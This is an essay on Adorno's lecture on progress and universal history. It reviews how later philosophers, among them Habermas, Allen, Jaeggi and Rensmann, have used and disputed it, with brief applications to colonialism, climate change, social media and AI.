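Adorno says that people must both construct universal history and deny it. They must deny it because, after the catastrophes of the past and with more to come, it would be cynical to claim that history follows a plan for the better. But he also argues that historians who see only separate facts encourage people to accept whatever exists. These historians miss that the fragments of history are connected by the control of nature, which advances to control over people and finally over their inner nature.

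Anyone who reads the sentence alone will probably think it states a theory of pure decline, and the lines after it reinforce that impression. Adorno writes that history culminates in organised humanity's total threat to human beings, and that Hegel's world spirit could be defined as "permanent catastrophe".

Between these two statements, however, Adorno writes that the profit motive drives the production on which everyone's life depends, and that it may end in everyone's death. He also finds something reconciling in it, because without it people could not live at all, and so could not live differently. The profit motive created the possibility of living differently, but can just as easily destroy it. This hope is more guarded than the one he attached to the bomb in 1962.

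O'Connor cautions against reading the sentence as declinism, which he defines as the view that an identifiable, irrevocable and inevitable process has eroded some satisfactory state of affairs. The sentence seems at first to simply reverse Hegel's story of improvement, but Adorno holds that history is discontinuous as well as continuous. O'Connor's example is Greek democracy, which people like to see as an early stage of modern democracy, although parts of it are repugnant to modern democrats. If periods differ this much, no single account of progress or decline can cover them all. In the magazine article *Brian O'Connor explains why Adorno is not the enemy of the Enlightenment*, O'Connor adds that people who want social change need some idea of progress, and that Adorno keeps one, which is averting catastrophe.

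O'Connor does not think this fully clears Adorno. If every period shares in the control of nature, then the periods are comparable and their history has a clear direction. He looks for a defence in *Minima Moralia*, where Adorno wants historians to attend also to what fell by the wayside of victory and defeat. But he concludes that continuity still predominates, which reopens the possibility of a universal history of decline.

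He may concede too much here, because a history can have a direction without being a decline. Adorno's line begins with savagery and a weapon, not with a satisfactory state that people later lost. One could draw other lines, such as from herbal remedies to antibiotics. Adorno presumably chose weapons because they could end all the other lines, and no medicine could undo that. This is a good reason to worry about weapons first, but not to treat their development as the direction of history as a whole.

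Adorno does not treat the process as inevitable either. In the section that follows "Universal history", he asks whether conflict between people was necessary for the survival of the species, or whether it began with arbitrary seizures of power in prehistory. He doubts that facts could settle this, but he thinks the question matters because critics can go on thinking that things might one day be different only if they could have been different in the past.

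According to Adorno, Marx and Engels resisted this thought because they expected a revolution soon and wanted economic necessity to guarantee it. They could not have suspected that domination would outlast private ownership in the planned economies. Adorno wrote that the possibility of something different had by then shrunk to averting catastrophe in spite of everything.

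## How later readers have used and disputed the essay

After Adorno died in 1969, the philosophers who succeeded him in Frankfurt asked what entitled him to call one state of affairs a catastrophe and another an improvement.

### Habermas and the standards of criticism

Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant and later the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's next generation, charged in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undercuts its own standards. As Reynolds (2021) summarises the charge in *The Dialectic of Progress and the Cultivation of Resistance in Critical Social Theory*, Horkheimer and Adorno condemn modern life but portray reason as so bound up with domination that they can no longer justify the condemnation. If every argument is a disguised bid for power, theirs is too, and nobody has to accept it. Philosophers call this a performative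 contradiction.

Habermas avoided the problem by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Instrumental reason finds effective means to an end, and he thought it had a proper place in technology and administration. He looked for the standards of criticism in the other kind, which people use when they try to reach agreement with one another. In his view, trouble starts when instrumental reason takes over matters that people should settle by talking, as when a hospital manager uses a timetable to decide how long a nurse may sit with a dying patient.

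The charge fits the 1962 lecture less well than the earlier book, because Adorno says in the lecture that only reason could abolish domination. But he also says that reason is a single faculty, so he could not have accepted Habermas's division. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Habermas and the Light of Reason* presents the two men as answering the same dilemma, that history had refuted Hegel's confidence in reason and that attempts to revive an older metaphysics had also failed. On this account, Adorno looked for his answer mainly in art.

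Reynolds disagrees, citing Adorno's radio talks on education. Reynolds also replies to Habermas that Adorno did not think criticism needed foundations. In a 1966 talk, Adorno said that the first demand on education is that Auschwitz should not happen again, and that trying to justify this demand would be monstrous. This is convincing about Auschwitz, but less helpful when people on both sides can point to suffering, such as villagers who will lose their homes to a dam and patients whose hospital has no electricity. Someone then has to give reasons for choosing between them, and Habermas at least tried to explain what would make such reasons acceptable.

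### Faith in progress and nostalgia

In the early 1990s, Lowy and Varikas asked whether Adorno was nostalgic. They place him close to the romantics, who criticised industrial society in the name of older values, but argue that he wanted to fulfil the hopes of the past rather than restore it. They quote his remark in *Minima Moralia* that one task of thought is to use reactionary arguments against Western civilisation for progressive ends.

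Adorno rejected Oswald Spengler's politics but thought that Spengler had taken the possibility of a return to barbarism seriously when liberals had not. He was harder on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He praised Huxley for refusing to believe that the excesses of technical civilisation would correct themselves, but complained that Huxley blamed machines for what the pursuit of profit had done with them and had no idea of any action that could change things. Lowy and Varikas find the second complaint unfair, since Adorno would never have demanded such an idea from Kafka or Beckett. They are right about the double standard, but the first complaint does explain Adorno's objection to nostalgia. People who blame machines will want to get rid of them and may leave the social arrangements alone.

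Lowy and Varikas argue that believers in progress and those who despair of it make the same mistake of turning what has happened so far into a law. Adorno refused both positions. Their best example is his treatment of comparison. A society that measures everyone by one standard can treat every difference as a defect, but the same standard lets a servant compare her life with her mistress's and say "we too". They suggest that this blow to the legitimacy of domination may be the only progress so far, because every revolt since has drawn on it. This seems too strict, as Adorno himself lists more improvements in the lecture.

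They do not entirely clear Adorno of nostalgia. They note that he valued German universities, theatres and museums because princes, and later the state, had kept them out of the market, and they consider melancholy the main tone of his work. They also find it odd that he discussed only the reactionary romantics, since Rousseau and Blake had criticised modern society in the hope of revolution, as Benjamin did later.

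### Allen's two ideas of progress

The American philosopher Amy Allen took up the essay in *The End of Progress* (2016), after Habermas and two later Frankfurt School philosophers, Axel Honneth and Rainer Forst, had spent decades looking for the standards that Adorno was supposed to lack. She argues that their search led them back to the idea of progress. Habermas and Honneth, for example, treat modern European societies as the result of a long learning process, and therefore treat those societies' values as valid for everyone.

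Allen separates two conceptions of progress. As Ng (2019) explains, the backward-looking one is that progress is a historical "fact", shown by the supposed moral and rational superiority of modern Europe. The forward-looking one is that progress is an imperative to free people from domination and injustice. Allen rejects the first and keeps the second.

Allen's main reason is colonialism. European powers justified their rule by saying that the people they conquered were at an earlier stage of development. In an exchange with five critics, published in *Emancipation, Progress, Critique* (Azmanova, Saar and colleagues, 2018), she says that telling people they are wrong differs politically from telling them they are backward. If a colonial official tells a village council that its land law is unjust, the council can defend the law and criticise his. If he says instead that his own country outgrew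 such laws centuries ago, he assumes before any discussion that the council should learn from him.

Allen relies on Adorno to show that someone can stop claiming that history has progressed and still aim for progress. As she reads him, the Holocaust made that claim indefensible, but to give up on future progress would be to wallow in conservative despair. She takes "progress occurs where it ends" to mean that people can make progress only when they stop congratulating themselves on having made it. Her use of the sentence is reasonable but narrower than Adorno's, since he was writing about an end to the domination of nature.

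Allen holds firmly to freedom, equality and solidarity with those who suffer, but says that their justification comes from her own historical context. Her critics thought this position unstable. Socha reports the historian Martin Jay's objection that Allen does not explain how it avoids relativism, or why Adorno and her other main source, the French philosopher Michel Foucault, should escape the charge of Eurocentrism. Another critic, Shabani, argues that anyone who attacks the idea of progress must regard the attack as a step forward. Allen answers a similar argument from Forst by saying that her criticism implies only that it would be better to drop the colonial idea, not that history is moving that way. This seems right, since a doctor can say that a patient would be better off without a drug and have no theory about the history of medicine.

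### Can the past be left out?

In the exchange, the Frankfurt philosopher Martin Saar doubts that the two conceptions can be separated. He says philosophers invented the idea of progress to join past, present and future in one continuous story, so anyone who keeps the word keeps some of the story. He would rather speak of politics, learning and emancipation. Allen replies that by progress she means roughly what he means by politics, namely particular reductions in domination, judged by standards that people continue to question. By then they disagree about little except the word. Saar's own terms also involve the past, since saying that people have learned something means comparing them with how they were before.

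Allen allows for such comparisons by distinguishing "historical progress", a story about history as a whole, from "progress in history", a local improvement. Reynolds (2022), in *Critique Without Normative Foundations*, illustrates the distinction with the abolition of slavery in the United States, which improved millions of lives. But calling abolition a stage in a general advance towards justice would strengthen the kind of story that had helped to justify slavery.

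Reynolds still thinks that Allen's division misrepresents Adorno. He argues that people could not conceive of a world without hunger before they had the means of mass production and distribution, and Adorno likewise says that a world without violence became imaginable only in the age of the bomb. The aim for the future therefore depends on what has developed in the past. Reynolds mainly has in mind the spread of capitalism, which he does not regard as a moral improvement. He says capitalism can absorb moral gains, as when financiers tightened their hold on American politics after abolition. Allen could accept all of this, since her objection is to the claim that Europe's past makes it morally superior.

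Adorno's list of past improvements, such as the end of slavery and protection against famine and epidemics, is a bigger difficulty for Allen, since he thought progress would be an empty idea without them. That is plausible, because people who demand an end to famine know what they are asking for partly from societies that have ended it. Allen can count each of these gains as progress in history. Her aim for the future would then draw its content from the past without implying that the people who made the gains are superior to anyone else. But the list also includes farming and the end of the fear of demons, steps that colonial writers used to rank peoples, so Allen has to give up that part of Adorno's view.

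The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, another contributor to the exchange, objects that Allen ignores technology. His example is police killings of black Americans. Reformers may not be able to change the attitudes of racist officers, but they can press for body cameras, better training in the use of lethal force and effective disciplinary procedures. If these measures save lives, the technical and administrative change is also a moral one. Allen replies that she set technology aside because she lacked the expertise, and she welcomes his argument as an extension of hers.

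Feenberg's example fits Adorno's view that technical progress and true progress are connected wherever people relieve suffering. But Feenberg also says that abolition is now so deeply embedded in law, education, the economy and technology that regression is inconceivable. Yet Germany was highly industrialised when it forced millions of foreigners and prisoners to work for it during the Second World War. Adorno was surely right that people can lose any progress they have made.

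### Jaeggi on learning and regression

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in Berlin, published her account of progress in 2023 and restated it in 2025. She thinks progress is a way in which societies change, rather than a fact or an ideal. Societies progress by solving problems so that experience accumulates and people get better at solving the next ones. They need not know where they are going, just as the inventor of the telephone was not trying to make a smartphone. She is especially interested in "second-order problems", which are failures in a society's means of dealing with its problems. A bad harvest is an ordinary problem. If officials hide it because they are afraid of their superiors, the society has a second-order problem as well.

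Like Jaeggi, Adorno thought of progress as getting away from evils, and he refused to describe the better state in any detail. But he and Jaeggi would recognise regression by different signs. For Jaeggi, regression is a systematic blockage in learning, so a government is already regressing when it closes the office that counts hungry people. Adorno would look for the return of barbarism itself, such as torture, and he thought technical progress could help bring it back.

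The two tests usually agree, but not always. Jaeggi says that if she woke up one morning able to fly, she would not have made progress in flying, because she would have learned nothing. By the same reasoning, a country has made no progress if its famine ends only because foreigners send food. Adorno would have more reason to call this progress, since people are no longer starving. Conversely, a secret police force may become very good at torture by learning from every mistake. Adorno can call that regression at once, while Jaeggi first has to show that the society's learning is blocked, presumably because the police silence their victims. Her test does give an earlier warning, because governments often suppress bad news before the worst happens.

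### A united humanity and decolonisation

Kiloh (2025), in *Total Disaster*, raises the colonial question again, asking whether Adorno, in hoping for a united humanity, simply extends a European idea of the human being to everyone else. She admits that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* contains a dubious anthropology of "primitive man" and his magic. But she thinks people can now read the book as an attempt to work through this fantasy, in which modern people project their own barbarity onto an imagined past. She suggests looking in this light at the storming of the United States Capitol in 2021 and the vehement calls to punish the rioters. This is a good way to use the book today, but Adorno's list of things that people have left behind still includes the fear of demons.

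Kiloh's other argument is more persuasive. She grants that many non-Western cultures have achieved better relations with the rest of nature than anything in the European ideal of humanity. But these cultures are in constant danger because much of the world still lives by domination. A fishing community may look after its reef for centuries and then lose it because people on other continents burn coal, so it has its own reasons to want a humanity that acts together.

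Kiloh adds that such a humanity must not come at the expense of difference or of the non-human world. But if a united humanity decided to build a tidal power station on the reef, the community would need a right to refuse, and everyone else would need a way to deal with a refusal that harmed them. Kiloh does not say how this would work. Without an answer, a united humanity and decolonisation are compatible as ideals but could easily conflict in practice.

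### Climate, social media and artificial intelligence

Coal also connects the essay to climate change, which Adorno does not mention. Berlin argues that Adorno's near silence about nuclear war is useful for thinking about the subject. People tend to discuss both dangers as if humanity were all-powerful and helpless at once, and so they come to see catastrophe as fate. Berlin begins with a letter Adorno wrote to his parents after the Second World War, which Berlin thinks shows how people who feel responsible for past catastrophes can accept such violence as preordained.

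Berlin adds that if the world did end, people would have learned long before to find the processes that ended it reasonable. A government approving one more coal mine to save jobs is probably a good example. Berlin also thinks Adorno's work casts doubt on the term "Anthropocene", which describes the present as an age that humans have shaped. The domination of nature is not recent, and no single "man" is responsible for it, since an oil company and a small farmer, for example, have not contributed equally.

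Berlin sets Adorno against the habit of thinking about disaster on a global scale. This is hard to reconcile with the 1962 lecture, where Adorno says that only a global subject can avert the catastrophe. Rensmann builds on that claim. He thinks that climate change, which he acknowledges Adorno could not have anticipated, makes the need for a global subject more obvious. He adds that this subject would have to be democratic, because people need rights and free criticism to act as a humanity at all. This follows from what Adorno wrote elsewhere about democracy, but it does not settle what to do until such a subject exists. Emissions from dictatorships warm the planet as much as any others, so democracies have to bargain with governments that Rensmann would not count as steps towards it.

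Rensmann also writes of progress "from the slingshot to TikTok". He argues that social media companies measure and sell every human reaction, and that their platforms make young people less able to think critically and more willing to submit to authority. Adorno worried about radio in the 1940s, but the argument about TikTok is Rensmann's own. He overstates his case when he writes that hours of watching such videos "literally kills your brain". The comparison with the bomb is also misleading, because a nuclear war would itself be a catastrophe, whereas social media might make people worse at preventing one. Rensmann accepts that digital technology could be useful if profit no longer governed it.

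Rensmann also applies the essay to artificial intelligence (AI). He fears that governments will use AI for surveillance, as he says China already does, and that it blurs the boundary between human and artificial activity. Yet he does not consider this blurring a profoundly new moral problem, because Adorno had already denied that anyone is fully independent of nature and society. He counts medical AI as possible moral progress if it helps doctors detect diseases and operate more safely, even when companies developed it for profit. The main problem, he says, is unequal access. Adorno reasoned in much the same way about hunger.

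Rensmann defends the idea of humanity against posthumanists, who want to give human beings a less central place. He mocks those who treat stones and jellyfish as partners in dialogue, and insists that there can be no progress without humanity. But he agrees with some posthumanists that people should treat animals very differently, and he wants solidarity to include them. Adorno's remarks in the essay on Nietzsche and the beaten horse give this view some support.
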